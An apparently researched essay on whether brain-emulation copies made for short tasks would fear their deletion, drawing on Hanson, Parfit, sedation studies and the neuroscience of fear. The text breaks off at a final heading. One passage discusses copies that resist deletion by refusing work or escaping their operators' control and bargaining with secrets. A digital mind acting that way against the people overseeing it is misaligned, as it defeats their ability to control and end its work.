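# Would Brain Emulations Fear Their Own Deletion? Inherited Human Death Aversion and Short-Lived Copies

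## What is a spur, and why does its attitude to deletion matter?

A whole-brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, and nobody is close. Because an emulation would be data, whoever held it could copy, store or erase it. Some writers therefore expect emulations to do much of their work through spurs, which are copies made for a short task, usually lasting a day or less, after which their maker deletes them or lets them retire. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about how this might go, expects emulations to accept the deletion of their spurs calmly. But a spur would have an emulated human brain, and humans generally don't face their own deaths calmly.

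### Porting a brain

Hanson described the basic procedure in *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 article in the magazine Extropy. Suppose neuroscientists learn to identify the brain's small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and to predict how each unit changes as its neighbours act on it. Suppose they can also take a particular brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer that runs all the unit models together, with the same wiring, should then respond to a given input much as the brain did. Nobody needs to know how the brain produces a sentence or a decision. Hanson compares the procedure to porting old software to a new machine, which requires programmers to understand the program's language but not how the program works.

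An engineer who designed a mind from scratch could perhaps leave out the fear of death, but one who ports a human mind without understanding it gets whatever that mind contains. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) allows for only a limited set of tweaks, small changes that engineers find by trial without understanding the whole. Engineers also couldn't model the reasoning in detail and the emotions only roughly. The Extropy article predicts that models that get details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would mostly go mad or attempt suicide, so an emulation fit for work would have working emotions.

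*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make one up, while an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The same distinction should hold for attitudes. A simulated worker might accept deletion cheerfully because its makers trained it to produce cheerful sentences, whereas an emulated worker's attitude would come from the same mechanisms that produce the attitude in the human.

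As of 2026, the most advanced attempts at brain emulation are of fruit flies. In March the company Eon Systems described, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a model of about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, based on the wiring map of an adult fly's brain. The model steers a virtual body towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. Eon's engineers acknowledge that it largely lacks learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger, all of which a study of fear would need, and that the walking comes from separate controllers that imitate real flies. In September Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date, and within days hobbyists had versions of it playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these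 demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map records how many connections run between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no laboratory had recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre. Their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, considers emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons plausible within the decade, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human simulation as "likely a few decades away". Nobody can yet ask an emulation how it feels about deletion, so any claim about a spur's feelings is an inference from human beings.

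### Copying, saving, slowing, stopping

The computer that runs an emulation holds the complete state of the model brain at every moment. An operator can save that state and use it as a template for copies. If the operator loads it into a second computer while the first keeps running, there are two minds that start with exactly the same memories and habits and diverge as their experiences differ. The one that carries on with its life afterwards is called the original, though at the instant of copying nothing inside either mind marks it as the original or the copy. All the emulations that descend from one scanned human make up a copy family, which Hanson calls a clan.

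An operator can also pause an emulation and restart it later, and the emulation would notice only that the clock had jumped. The operator can adjust its speed too. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed. He also thinks emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time.

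Deletion means stopping a copy for good and keeping no saved state of it. The template usually survives, so the loss is the copy's experience since it was made, which for a spur may be an hour or a day. The alternative is retirement, in which the copy keeps running after its task, usually at a slow speed that takes less computing power.

### A working day

In *The Age of Em*, emulations make spurs at the start of the workday, and the spurs end or retire by the time it is over. Spurs do most of the work in the economy Hanson describes, and many of their tasks take about an hour.

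Hanson's example of an emulation in 1994 was a contract lawyer. Suppose she wakes in a virtual flat, eats breakfast, and agrees to be copied eight times because eight contracts need review. A moment later there are nine of her, and all nine remember eating breakfast and agreeing to be copied. The original goes on with her day. Each of the others finds a contract on the desk and realizes from it that she is a copy. She reads it, marks up the doubtful clauses and writes a summary. The quickest copy finishes before lunch and the slowest towards evening. Each sends her summary to the original and stops running, and the hardware is used for another job. The original reads the eight summaries over dinner, with no memory of writing them. Tomorrow's spurs will remember that dinner, but nobody will remember reviewing the contracts.

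Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. He expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours a day, and an employer who ends a spur after work doesn't have to pay for computing during the other twelve. That alone halves the cost, and holidays would add to the saving. The disadvantage is that anything the spur learns on the job is lost when it ends. Spurs are given short tasks because of fatigue. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's 2016 Slate Star Codex review of the book, Hanson draws on research on human workers to say that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent a minute and recovers by about 1 percent a minute of rest, so people need a break every hour or two. A spur can finish before it needs one. Alexander describes how a hospital might use this. It saves a surgeon's emulation after a good night's sleep, and a copy operates until she tires,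 finishes the operation she is on and disappears. A fresh copy from the same saved state then takes the next patient, so the hospital never has to wait for a surgeon to sleep.

Carl Shulman had already proposed the general method in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). An operator would save a worker's state at regular intervals, find when the worker was most productive, and use the state saved at that moment as a template. A copy in that state would do each short task, after which the operator would immediately delete the copy and run a new one on the same hardware for the next task. For longer jobs, the worker would first learn the background, and the operator would then take a new snapshot and copy it for each part of the job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour, but it would require "the deletion of enormous numbers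 of short-lived emulations". Like Hanson, he extrapolates his figure from how humans tire, get bored and sleep.

Retirement would avoid the deletions, and Hanson calls slow retirement very cheap, which is true for one spur. At a thousandth of human speed, a retired spur takes a thousand days to use as much computing as it would in one day at full speed. But the lawyer makes eight spurs a day. After a thousand days she has eight thousand retirees, which together use as much computing as eight emulations running at full speed around the clock, more than the day's working spurs use. Unless computing keeps getting cheaper fast enough to offset this, retiring every spur cancels the saving that made spurs attractive.

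The whole economic picture also depends on Hanson's assumption that artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived, leaving a long period of high demand for emulated workers. As of the end of 2026, that order of events looks very unlikely. The question of how a spur would feel about deletion still matters, because it comes up whenever anyone copies an emulation for a short task, whatever the economy.

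### What the spur makes of it

Hanson expects emulations to regard the ending of a short-lived copy as "a part of them they choose not to remember". On this "forgetting view", deletion for the spur is like the original losing its memory of a few hours. In 1994 he compared it to a party one was too drunk to recall. The description fits the original very well, because she made a choice at breakfast and by evening doesn't remember some of the hours since. It fits the spur less obviously, because at six o'clock the lawyer at the desk remembers everything, including agreeing to this at breakfast, and is still living through the hours that will be lost.

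The memory of agreeing may help. Oesterheld argues in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* that emulations will feel responsible for their own existence, since a copy of themselves made the decision, and so will be less likely to resent it. He adds that resentment remains possible, citing Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which opens with a new copy who resents existing at all. Death aversion here means everything in a person that resists dying, from bodily alarm to dread at the thought of not existing. Copying leaves it unchanged, so a spur has it if the original human did. It is uncertain whether deletion at the end of a spur's day would trigger it.

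Whether spurs fear deletion matters first because of the distress it could cause. One lawyer who uses eight spurs a day would end nearly three thousand a year, and Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies. Even if fear made spurs work less well, employers would have only a weak financial reason to keep them calm, because many unhappy spurs could still be profitable. If spurs halve the cost of a job, a spur so anxious that she does only two thirds of her work is still a quarter cheaper than an ordinary emulation. Fear would have to destroy half her output before the employer lost money on her, or two thirds of it at the upper end of Hanson's range.

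Refusal is a harder problem for an employer. Pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal motivate people by affecting their future, and a spur who will soon be deleted has no future of her own. She does the work because she cares what happens to the original or the copy family, or because she takes pride in the job. If, partway through the job, she stops thinking of the original as herself, the employer has little to offer her except retirement and little to threaten her with except pain. The original would also have reason to worry, because she might be the spur next time, and she could stop agreeing to be copied.

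Spurs who fear deletion may also try to escape. Shulman's scheme needs copies who will sacrifice themselves for the group, and Shulman says outright that self-concerned emulations "would prefer to escape". A single escape would ruin some of the most valuable uses of spurs. In Hanson's world, police spurs read private records, report only the crimes they find, and then end. Two emulations who distrust each other can each put a spur into a sealed computer, where the spurs talk freely and only a yes or a no comes out. People can trust these arrangements because everything else the spur knows is deleted with it. A spur who badly wants to go on living has a motive to get out and a secret to bargain with. Guards and locks would help, but they cost money, and spurs are meant to save money.

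None of this depends on settling whether deletion is death. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person survives when her body is destroyed and an exact copy carries on elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards survival and slightly fewer towards death. Even a proof either way would not tell us how a spur would feel. She might be convinced that she lives on in the original and still be afraid as deletion approaches. She might also believe that deletion is death and face it calmly, like the soldier in Shulman's paper who is willing to die for her country a hundred million times over. Another doubt is whether a computer model feels anything. Hanson replied in Extropy that a good enough model must at least act as if it does, since it acts like the original brain. Acting that way is enough to cause refusal, escape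 and lost work, though the spur would be distressed only if she could actually feel.

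## What would it be for a spur to feel its ending as forgetting?

People sometimes live through an hour they won't remember, and they don't usually treat the end of that hour as a death. The forgetting view assumes that a spur could feel the same way about its deletion. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described such an hour from his own experience.

### The pill and the party

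Parfit sometimes took a sleeping pill that left him awake for about an hour, and the next morning he could remember nothing of the second half of it. During that half-hour he was on what he calls a psychological branch line. He remembered his whole past, but the man who woke up in his bed would carry on from where he had been before the half-hour began. If he solved a practical problem in that time, he had to write himself a letter and leave it where he would find it. He once found such a letter under his razor, with no memory of having written it.

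The lawyer's spur does much the same when she sends her summary to the original. But the original is awake and active while the spur works, and nothing in the pill case corresponds to that. Parfit imagines a case with this kind of overlap, in which a machine on Earth scans him and builds an exact replica on Mars. The machine leaves his own body in place but damages his heart, so that he will die within days, and he can talk to the replica over an intercom. Parfit thinks the dying man has almost everything that matters in survival. In his view, psychological continuity is what matters, meaning the links of memory, intention and character between a person at one time and a person at another, and the replica has those links to the man who stepped into the machine that morning. To make the overlap seem less strange, he asks readers to imagine dividing their minds into two streams for ten minutes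 during an exam, with each stream unaware of what the other is thinking.

Parfit's view depends on the overlap being short. If the replica had been living its own life for forty years, he would call the relation better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". He thinks an overlap of ten minutes makes no real difference. A spur that lasts an hour or a day is far closer to ten minutes than to forty years, so on his view it loses little by being deleted. *Fission, sameness, and survival*, a later critique, argues that the case can't be stated coherently in Parfit's own terms, because the relation he cares about holds across the two branches as well as along each of them. This is a problem for his theory, but if anything it would tie the spur more closely to the original.

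Hanson first used the comparison with a forgotten party for a different case. In *Extropy*, he imagines an emulation who could make a copy for a venture that might pay very well but will most likely fail, leaving the copy without money to rent its hardware. He writes that many people would refuse because they dislike the idea of such a "death". Others would think it not much worse than forgetting a party, and he expects competition to favour them. This copy can hope to succeed until quite late, but the spurs of *The Age of Em*, to whom Hanson later extended the idea, have no such hope because their deletion is planned from the start.

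### Is it really like forgetting?

Some of Hanson's readers have objected that drink and drugs don't do to a brain what deletion does. Someone who wakes up after a party may have lost some memories, but she has the same brain that was at the party, and the rest of its state follows from what happened there. After a spur is deleted, nothing in the original's brain follows from what happened in the spur's. To match deletion, a drug would have to restart the brain from an earlier state. Someone who took it at eight o'clock, halfway through a sentence, would finish the same sentence again when it wore off at midnight. The drug would have to keep a complete record of her brain at eight and write it back over her brain at midnight, which would make her case the same as the spur's.

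This seems right, and it removes most of the comfort in the comparison. People are relaxed about forgetting a party because they know from experience what the next day is like. Nobody has that kind of experience of being restarted. Parfit could reply that any cause of the psychological links will do. But that is a view about what is worth caring about, and it leaves open how anyone would feel shortly before their ending.

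The other objection is that it isn't clear which "I" chooses not to remember. The lawyer chose at breakfast, but if her spur is asked at six o'clock whether she wants to remember this afternoon, she can answer that she would like to go on and remember it herself. Reviewing a contract takes an entire human mind, which can also think about its own situation. One of Hanson's readers couldn't see why any copy in that position would choose to end.

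Defenders answer that this assumes today's idea of a person. An emulation who was used to copying, they say, would think of deletion as stopping one branch of herself from drifting further from the rest. She might want the branch to continue if it had learned something she valued, but she would weigh that without thinking her own life was at stake. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested how people might come to think this way. He finds it compelling that if there were two identical copies of him, no fact would settle which was really him. He suspects that people feel otherwise because humans evolved without ever being duplicated. He can easily imagine that if duplication became common and evolution continued, the idea of a copy's survival would replace the idea of one's own.

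Ngo isn't certain of this. He says he doesn't understand something about expecting to be one copy rather than another, and for now he would strongly prefer an upload that left his original brain intact. His suggestion would also take time to apply, because the first emulations would come from people who grew up without duplicates, and each of their spurs would start with that upbringing.

Changing a concept might not change the feelings anyway. Parfit gives an example, borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, of people who enter a machine every year that destroys their bodies and builds younger replicas. They think of themselves as "series-persons", who last through the whole chain of bodies. Parfit tells his readers that for the rest of the book his own pronouns refer to series-persons. He can make that change in one sentence, but he might still have been afraid to enter the machine.

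### Saying, acting and minding

The claim that spurs won't mind deletion could be about what they say, what they do or how they feel. Suppose that at six o'clock the lawyer's spur tells a colleague she doesn't mind. She may be reporting how she feels, or repeating what people in her copy family always say or what she sincerely thought at breakfast. Then she sends her summary and presses the button that stops her. She has acted as if she doesn't mind, and that may be enough for an employer. But people often go through with things they dread. A nervous patient walks into the operating theatre because she has decided to, and a spur might press the button out of loyalty or pride, or because refusing would embarrass the family. One of Hanson's critics points out that honeybees sacrifice themselves for the hive, so competition among emulations could just as well produce spurs who think deletion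 is death and accept it.

Not minding has two parts, and a spur can have one without the other. The first is whose future she looks forward to. She knows that the original will have dinner with a friend. If she looks forward to that dinner as people look forward to their own plans, she thinks of the evening as hers. She might instead love the original and be glad for her, but expect nothing for herself after six. Parfit makes this distinction when he compares concern for one's own future with concern for someone one loves. If he learned that a person he loved would soon be in great pain, he might be more distressed than if the pain were going to be his, but he wouldn't anticipate it.

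The other part is alarm, meaning the pounding heart and the urge to get away. It comes from brain systems that don't depend on philosophical conclusions. Some airline passengers are sure the plane will land safely but still grip the armrests. A spur who fully expected to wake up as the original could be frightened in the same way. But a tired or absorbed spur might expect nothing after six and feel no alarm.

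If the forgetting view is taken literally, the spur must both look forward to the original's tomorrow and feel no alarm. A spur who does only one of these may still work well, but her ending doesn't feel much like forgetting a party. Her words and actions at six o'clock fit several of these states, so they aren't enough to show which one she is in.

### People who won't remember

Sedation with midazolam comes close to testing the comparison. Doctors often use this drug, which can stop the brain from storing new memories while the patient is still awake. *Midazolam for sedation before procedures in adults and children* defines moderate sedation as a state in which the patient is clearly less conscious but still responds. Clinicians commonly tell patients beforehand that they may remember little. Such a patient agrees to live through half an hour that she will probably not remember, which is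 roughly what the lawyer agrees to at breakfast.

"Probably" overstates the chance that a sedated patient will forget. In *Efficacy and safety of midazolam combined with dezocine for sedation and analgesia*, 33 of the 45 patients in the sedation group remembered all of their endoscopy, eight remembered part of it and four remembered nothing. *Children's experiences with conscious sedation in dental care*, a Norwegian study, found that 51.2 percent of sedated children remembered their treatment. It also cites an analysis of 54 trials by Viana and colleagues, in which midazolam and related drugs made amnesia about three times as likely as a placebo did, yet about 47 percent of the treated children still kept some memory. A sedated patient therefore can't be sure, as a spur can, that she won't later remember what she is experiencing.

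Patients who forget a procedure seem, at least sometimes, to have been in pain during it. *Remimazolam for procedural sedation in the emergency department* followed 103 emergency patients who received remimazolam, a close relative of midazolam. Staff saw signs of pain in 41 percent of them. Afterwards, 96 percent had no memory of the procedure, and all but two said they remembered no pain. The staff rated every procedure a success for everyone involved. Some patients who showed signs of pain may have been too deeply sedated to feel any, so the 41 percent can't be taken as the share who suffered and forgot. Still, the results show that a patient's later report of no pain is weak evidence that the procedure was painless.

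*Validity of Bronchoscopist Assessment of Patient Discomfort During Flexible Bronchoscopy* (Usui, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to comparing the two points of view. During a bronchoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube into the lungs, and patients often cough and struggle. The doctors rated each patient's discomfort on a five-point scale from what they had seen, and the patients rated their own after the sedation wore off.

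| | Opioid alone (113 patients) | Opioid and midazolam (64 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort, rated by the doctor | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Discomfort, rated by the patient afterwards | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Patient's memory of the procedure | 4.7 | 2.9 |

The midazolam patients may have had a bad time, as their doctors thought, and then forgotten it, but the figures also fit other explanations. The doctors chose who got midazolam, and those patients typically received half as much of the opioid, which suppresses coughing. They may have coughed more and looked worse than they felt. Nobody was blinded to the treatment, and Usui and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure amnesia properly and that it may have affected the scores. The two groups were about equally willing to have the procedure again, whatever midazolam did to patients' memory of the discomfort.

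Other studies have the same difficulty. Alzanad, Feyaza and Chapanduka, in *A study of patient-reported pain during bone marrow aspiration and biopsy*, found that midazolam lowered the pain patients reported, but they asked at least two weeks later and couldn't separate pain relief from forgetting. In *Randomized single-blind comparative study of the midazolam/pethidine combination and midazolam alone*, the 49 patients who had midazolam alone rated their worry before a bronchoscopy at 5.4 and their distress during it at 3.5, though their memory of the test was patchy. Expecting sedation evidently hadn't calmed them beforehand, but what worried them was the test.

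Using sedated people as stand-ins for spurs has another problem. *Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children* found that more lightly sedated children remembered more, and some described the whole treatment in detail, including the discomfort. So the patients most like a working spur, alert and able to follow what is going on, are also the most likely to keep their memories, and those drowsy enough to forget reliably couldn't do work such as reviewing a contract.

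Alcoholic blackout comes closer in one respect. A drinker in a blackout may go on talking, telling jokes and walking home while the brain stores no lasting record of any of it, and companions often notice nothing beyond ordinary drunkenness. But drinkers usually learn that they have lost the evening only the next day, when a friend tells them or they notice a gap in their memory. Their good spirits during the blackout therefore can't show how people feel when they know they will forget. Alcohol also dulls fear, and the evidence of what the drinker felt at the time comes mostly from what other people saw.

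Parfit with his pill is a better stand-in than either. He knew that he would forget and could think well enough to plan around it, so he wrote himself a note. Nothing in his account suggests that the knowledge bothered him, though he is only one man, and a philosopher with unusual views about the self.

All of these people, however, expect to wake up. The patient expects to come round in a recovery room, hear the results and go home, and Parfit expected to shave in the morning. Each of them was going to lose a stretch of experience and keep everything else, including the brain that was having the experience. They might be calm because people don't much mind when a stretch of their experience leaves no memory, or equally because they will still be there afterwards. We can't tell which from a patient's calm, because she forgets the experience but also survives it, and a spur may not survive.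 To separate the two explanations, we would need a patient who knows that she will never leave the table and that a copy of her from that morning will go home in her place, and no hospital has had such a patient.

If the spur really did look forward to the original's evening as her own, she would therefore be in the same emotional position as the patient, and the patient's calm would be fair evidence of how she would feel, drugs aside. Otherwise, we could learn very little about her from sedation.

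### Looking back and looking forward

Another of Parfit's thought experiments bears on spurs, though he meant it to be about time. He imagines waking up in hospital, where he is a patient for a perfectly safe but very painful operation. Patients must have it without an anaesthetic, and a drug then makes them forget it. The nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. He very much hopes he had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over. He thinks most people would hope for the same, even though it means ten times as much pain.

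Parfit wouldn't remember the pain in either case. Forgetting makes the past operation easy to accept, but it hardly makes the coming one easier. He points out that during the operation he would have all his memories and would feel every minute. He compares this to someone who knows he is about to die and then learns that his death will be painful. That person won't remember the pain either, yet it would be odd to tell him not to worry about it. Parfit also imagines learning that he has just spent a month in agony and been made to forget it. He says he would regret the wasted month but be completely indifferent to the agony itself.

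The original is in this second position every evening. If one of her spurs had a wretched afternoon, she may learn of it from a line at the end of the summary, and she can be sorry about it as one is sorry about a wasted month. The spur still has the afternoon ahead of her, and then her end. The forgetting view describes that end as it looks to the original afterwards, when only the original is left to report on it. After a thousand working days, the lawyer has sent off eight thousand spurs and can truthfully say that it has never bothered her, but she doesn't remember any of their endings at six o'clock. When she agrees again the next morning, her evidence includes nothing of what the spurs felt in the afternoons.

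Parfit thinks people would be better off without this bias towards the future. He imagines a man called Timeless, who takes as much pleasure in looking back as in looking forward. On the day before his death, Timeless isn't greatly troubled, because he has his whole life to look back on. A spur with the lawyer's forty years of memories would also have a lot to look back on. But, as Parfit complains, evolution didn't make people like Timeless, and an emulation of a human brain would presumably have the same bias as the human.

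He also saw that his own advice about the replica on Mars would be hard to take. Before he presses the button that starts the machine, he can easily look ahead to the replica's forty years of life, as the lawyer at breakfast can look ahead to her evening. Once he is the man left on Earth, he has to send his concern back to the moment of copying and then forward along the other life. He admits that this "would be difficult", but he doesn't count the difficulty against his view, since a true view about what matters may be hard to feel. To be calm at six o'clock, a spur has to shift her concern in this way as well as agree with him. She has only until six to learn how, and the next spur will have to learn it again because she too will start from breakfast.

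## What fear of death would an emulation inherit?

The lawyer's spur would start as a copy of the lawyer's brain, and a human brain resists death in more than one way. Defensive responses are fast reactions to danger, such as freezing, flight and panic. People share them with other animals, including mice, so they don't require any idea of death. Death anxiety is distress at the thought of one's own death, and it takes a mind that can picture the world going on without it. A hiker who slips on a cliff path grabs the nearest branch before she has time to think. A year later she may lie awake, safe in bed, waiting for a test result and thinking about her funeral. Whether deletion would cause either reaction depends on what triggers each one.

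### How fear changes as danger gets closer

In 1988 the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed that an animal's defences depend on how likely it thinks it is to be eaten by a predator. Fanselow Lab's *Predatory Imminence Continuum* describes these defences in a rat. If predators sometimes hunt in the area, the rat changes its pattern of meals. When it notices a predator, it freezes. As it freezes, the amygdala, a forebrain structure important for learned fear, acts on the lower part of the periaqueductal gray, a small region of the midbrain. If the predator touches it, the rat stops freezing and defends itself vigorously, and the upper part of the periaqueductal gray helps organize this response.

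Closeness in this theory includes time and probability as well as distance. It also depends on the threat, so a gazelle runs from a lion sooner than from a hyena. By one minute to six, a spur's deletion is very near in time and practically certain, though it never gets nearer in space.

In *Anxiety, fear, panic*, Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022) match the three stages to the states in their title. They gave some mice ten shocks over an hour and gave others none. Days later, after a single shock in a different chamber, the mice that had received the ten shocks froze more than the others. Back in the first chamber, bursts of white noise set off panicky movement in these mice, while the others hardly reacted. The study used only 16 mice, but the result fits a larger body of work on how one severe fright can make an animal more fearful afterwards. If human brains work similarly, every spur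 made from a template saved after a frightening experience would inherit the same readiness to panic. But mice can't report what they feel. For this reason, *The ecology of human fear* notes, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux wants researchers to distinguish defensive reactions from the conscious feeling of fear.

In *When Fear Is Near*, Mobbs, Petrovic and colleagues (2007) scanned the brains of 14 people as they steered a blue triangle through an on-screen maze, chased by a red circle. If the circle caught the triangle, the participant received either one or three electric shocks, and knew beforehand how many. While the circle was far away, activity was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people weigh up options. As the circle closed in, activity shifted to the periaqueductal gray, in the midbrain. The shift was strongest when participants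 expected three shocks, and people who reported more dread of being caught also showed more midbrain activity.

Later work supports the midbrain part of this result. According to a 2025 review, *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, people in a follow-up experiment steered worse and reported the most panic when capture was imminent. Their reports of panic correlated closely with activity in the periaqueductal gray. *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals*, another scanning study, found more activity in the brainstem and several other areas as a threat approached, but no area that became more active as it moved away. So there is better evidence for how the brain responds to nearby danger than to distant danger.

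The red circle was only a symbol, but people's defensive systems reacted to it because they knew what it meant. A clock on a spur's wall might have the same effect. But the circle meant pain, and the participants had felt the shocks. The same review describes an experiment that comes closer to deletion because it involved no pain. Participants had to keep a virtual bank away from moving snakes that would take points from them. Avoiding the snakes activated the amygdala and several other areas, though the participants could lose only points. Brain systems that deal with threats evidently respond to some losses that don't hurt. The experiment can't show whether they would respond to the painless loss of everything at a time announced in advance.

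### The suffocation alarm

Suffocation has its own alarm, which starts with a rise in carbon dioxide in the blood. Ordinary air contains about 0.04 percent carbon dioxide. In *Assessment of the autonomic response to a high dose CO2 inhalation challenge*, healthy volunteers inhaled air containing 35 percent, and their panic symptoms rose sharply over the next minute. When they later inhaled ordinary air again, their ratings had returned to their starting level. *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity* found that the distress grew with the dose, and that healthy people described it in the terms psychiatrists use to define panic. Knowing that they were inhaling a test gas in a laboratory didn't prevent the volunteers' panic. Carbon dioxide can cause panic even in patients whose amygdalas are badly damaged.

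*Acid–base dysregulation and chemosensory mechanisms in panic disorder* explains how the alarm works. Carbon dioxide passes easily from the blood into the brain, where it combines with water to form carbonic acid. The acid releases hydrogen ions, and sensors in the brain and elsewhere in the body detect the change. The psychiatrist Donald Klein proposed that people with panic disorder have an oversensitive version of this alarm, which goes off even when they have plenty of air. There is some doubt about his theory. *The Implications of the Diving Response in Reducing Panic Symptoms*, a small study, found no significant difference between how long patients and healthy people could hold their breath, and its results didn't support Klein. But his theory is about why some people panic without cause, so this doubt doesn't affect the finding that a large enough dose of carbon dioxide frightens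 almost anybody.

The alarm responds to blood chemistry. Learning that she will end later that day doesn't make a spur's blood more acidic, so it doesn't trigger the alarm.

### The thought of not existing

Death anxiety works in nearly the opposite way, because it can begin with a thought while the body is comfortable. *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* (Linssen and Lemmens, 2016) is one of the few papers to consider how emulations would feel about dying. It follows the anthropologist Ernest Becker in tracing death anxiety to symbolic thought. A person has a name, a history and an idea of herself as existing in time, so she can work out that her history will end.

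Psychologists usually measure death anxiety by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I am very much afraid to die", and scores vary a good deal. Each score combines several worries. Linssen and Lemmens cite the psychologist Robert Neimeyer's list, which includes not existing, the process of dying, separation, missing out, losing control, the unknown, what happens to the body, and the fear that death makes life pointless. Two people with the same score may therefore dread different things, and deletion would involve only some of them.

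### Did evolution produce a fear of death?

Some psychologists think the dread of death comes directly from an evolved drive to stay alive. In *From Biological Needs to Existential Motives*, Pyszczynski (2021) starts from the claim that natural selection gave all animals needs that motivate them to stay alive. He co-founded terror management theory, which adds that only humans know they will die. Wanting to live while knowing they will die could cause them overwhelming terror. According to the theory, people manage this terror by believing in a culture that will outlast them and feeling that they are valuable members of it.

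Navarrete and Fessler (2005), in *Normative Bias and Adaptive Challenges*, reject the premise that animals have a general instinct for survival. They give the example of Alaskan salmon, quoted in Cognition and Culture's *Is terror management theory dying?*. Salmon swim upstream to breed even though grizzly bears line the streams, whereas a salmon with a survival instinct would stay at sea. Natural selection favours leaving offspring, and staying alive is useful only insofar as it helps with that. On their view, a salmon may well fear predators but almost certainly doesn't fear death. They also find it implausible that evolution would produce an anxiety that regularly paralysed people until they calmed themselves with mental exercises, since anxiety is supposed to make an animal respond to danger.

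This second objection is weaker than the first. A commenter on the Cognition and Culture article pointed out that a useful anxiety still feels bad, so people will try to get rid of it. People take painkillers even though pain is useful too. *On the compatibility of terror management theory and perspectives on human evolution*, a longer reply by defenders of the theory, cites more than 300 supporting studies and argues that Navarrete and Fessler's own theory explains almost any behaviour as an attempt to keep allies.

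The salmon argument shows only that evolution needn't have produced a fear of death directly. Humans could still have one. They could have inherited fears of heights, predators, suffocation and strangers, and a general ability to imagine the future and want things from it. A child who learns that everyone dies would then have plenty of reasons to be upset, even if no part of her brain evolved specifically to fear non-existence. She wants to grow up and stay with her parents, and she can imagine the dark.

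The lawyer's emulation would copy an adult brain that had already learned all this, so she would have the fear on either account. The accounts differ over how it responds to circumstances. If it is a general fear of ceasing to exist, a spur should feel it whenever she believes that deletion will end her. If it is a combination of particular fears and wants, it should weaken when deletion involves fewer of the things she fears and the original gets more of the things she wants, though it can persist if some of its sources remain. The second account is more favorable to the forgetting view. It also seems more likely, because it doesn't require evolution to have produced a special fear of something that no animal before humans could think about.

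### An experiment that stopped working

Terror management theory also bears on spurs because it predicts how people behave when reminded of death. *Reminders of Mortality* describes the standard experiment. Some participants write about what will happen to them as they physically die and how the thought makes them feel, while others write about something else, such as watching television. After a distraction, all of them judge people who uphold or attack the values of their culture, such as one essayist who praises their country and another who criticizes it. The theory predicts that participants who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essayist more strongly than the others will.

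For decades, experiments seemed to show that raising concerns about death makes people defend their beliefs. An earlier analysis of the published experiments put the average effect at about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Hart (2019) wrote that hardly anybody doubted the effect. Researchers disagreed about whether death itself mattered or was just one of many threats with the same effect. Navarrete and Fessler, for instance, had found similar effects with scenarios that posed a problem but didn't make people think of death.

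Klein, Cook and colleagues then repeated one of the original experiments from 1994 in *Many Labs 4*, with more than 2,000 participants in 21 laboratories. Some laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory had approved, and others designed their own. The overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the earlier estimate.

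The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* allowed that the effect might appear only in certain political climates or after events such as terrorist attacks, but said the field now needed "a convincing demonstration" of the basic effect. One long-standing critic of the theory still believes in the effect because his own laboratory has found it more than a dozen times. The evidence is somewhat better for a different part of the theory. Rife et al. (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and found that reminders of death make thoughts of death come to mind more easily. But this increase was larger immediately than after a delay, whereas the theory holds that people first push such thoughts aside and that the thoughts return later. In July 2025 the psychologist Michael Inzlicht declared the social psychology of death dead. A week later, after his friend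 Steven Heine disagreed, he published *The Reports of Terror Management Theory's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

These results concern how people respond to their fear of death, not whether they have it. That matters to anyone who hopes that spurs will manage the fear by being loyal. If the original theory were right, reminding a spur of her deletion would make her more attached to her copy family and its values, which would suit an employer. After *Many Labs 4*, nobody should count on that effect, and a reminder might only make her think about being deleted.

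### Death and one's own face

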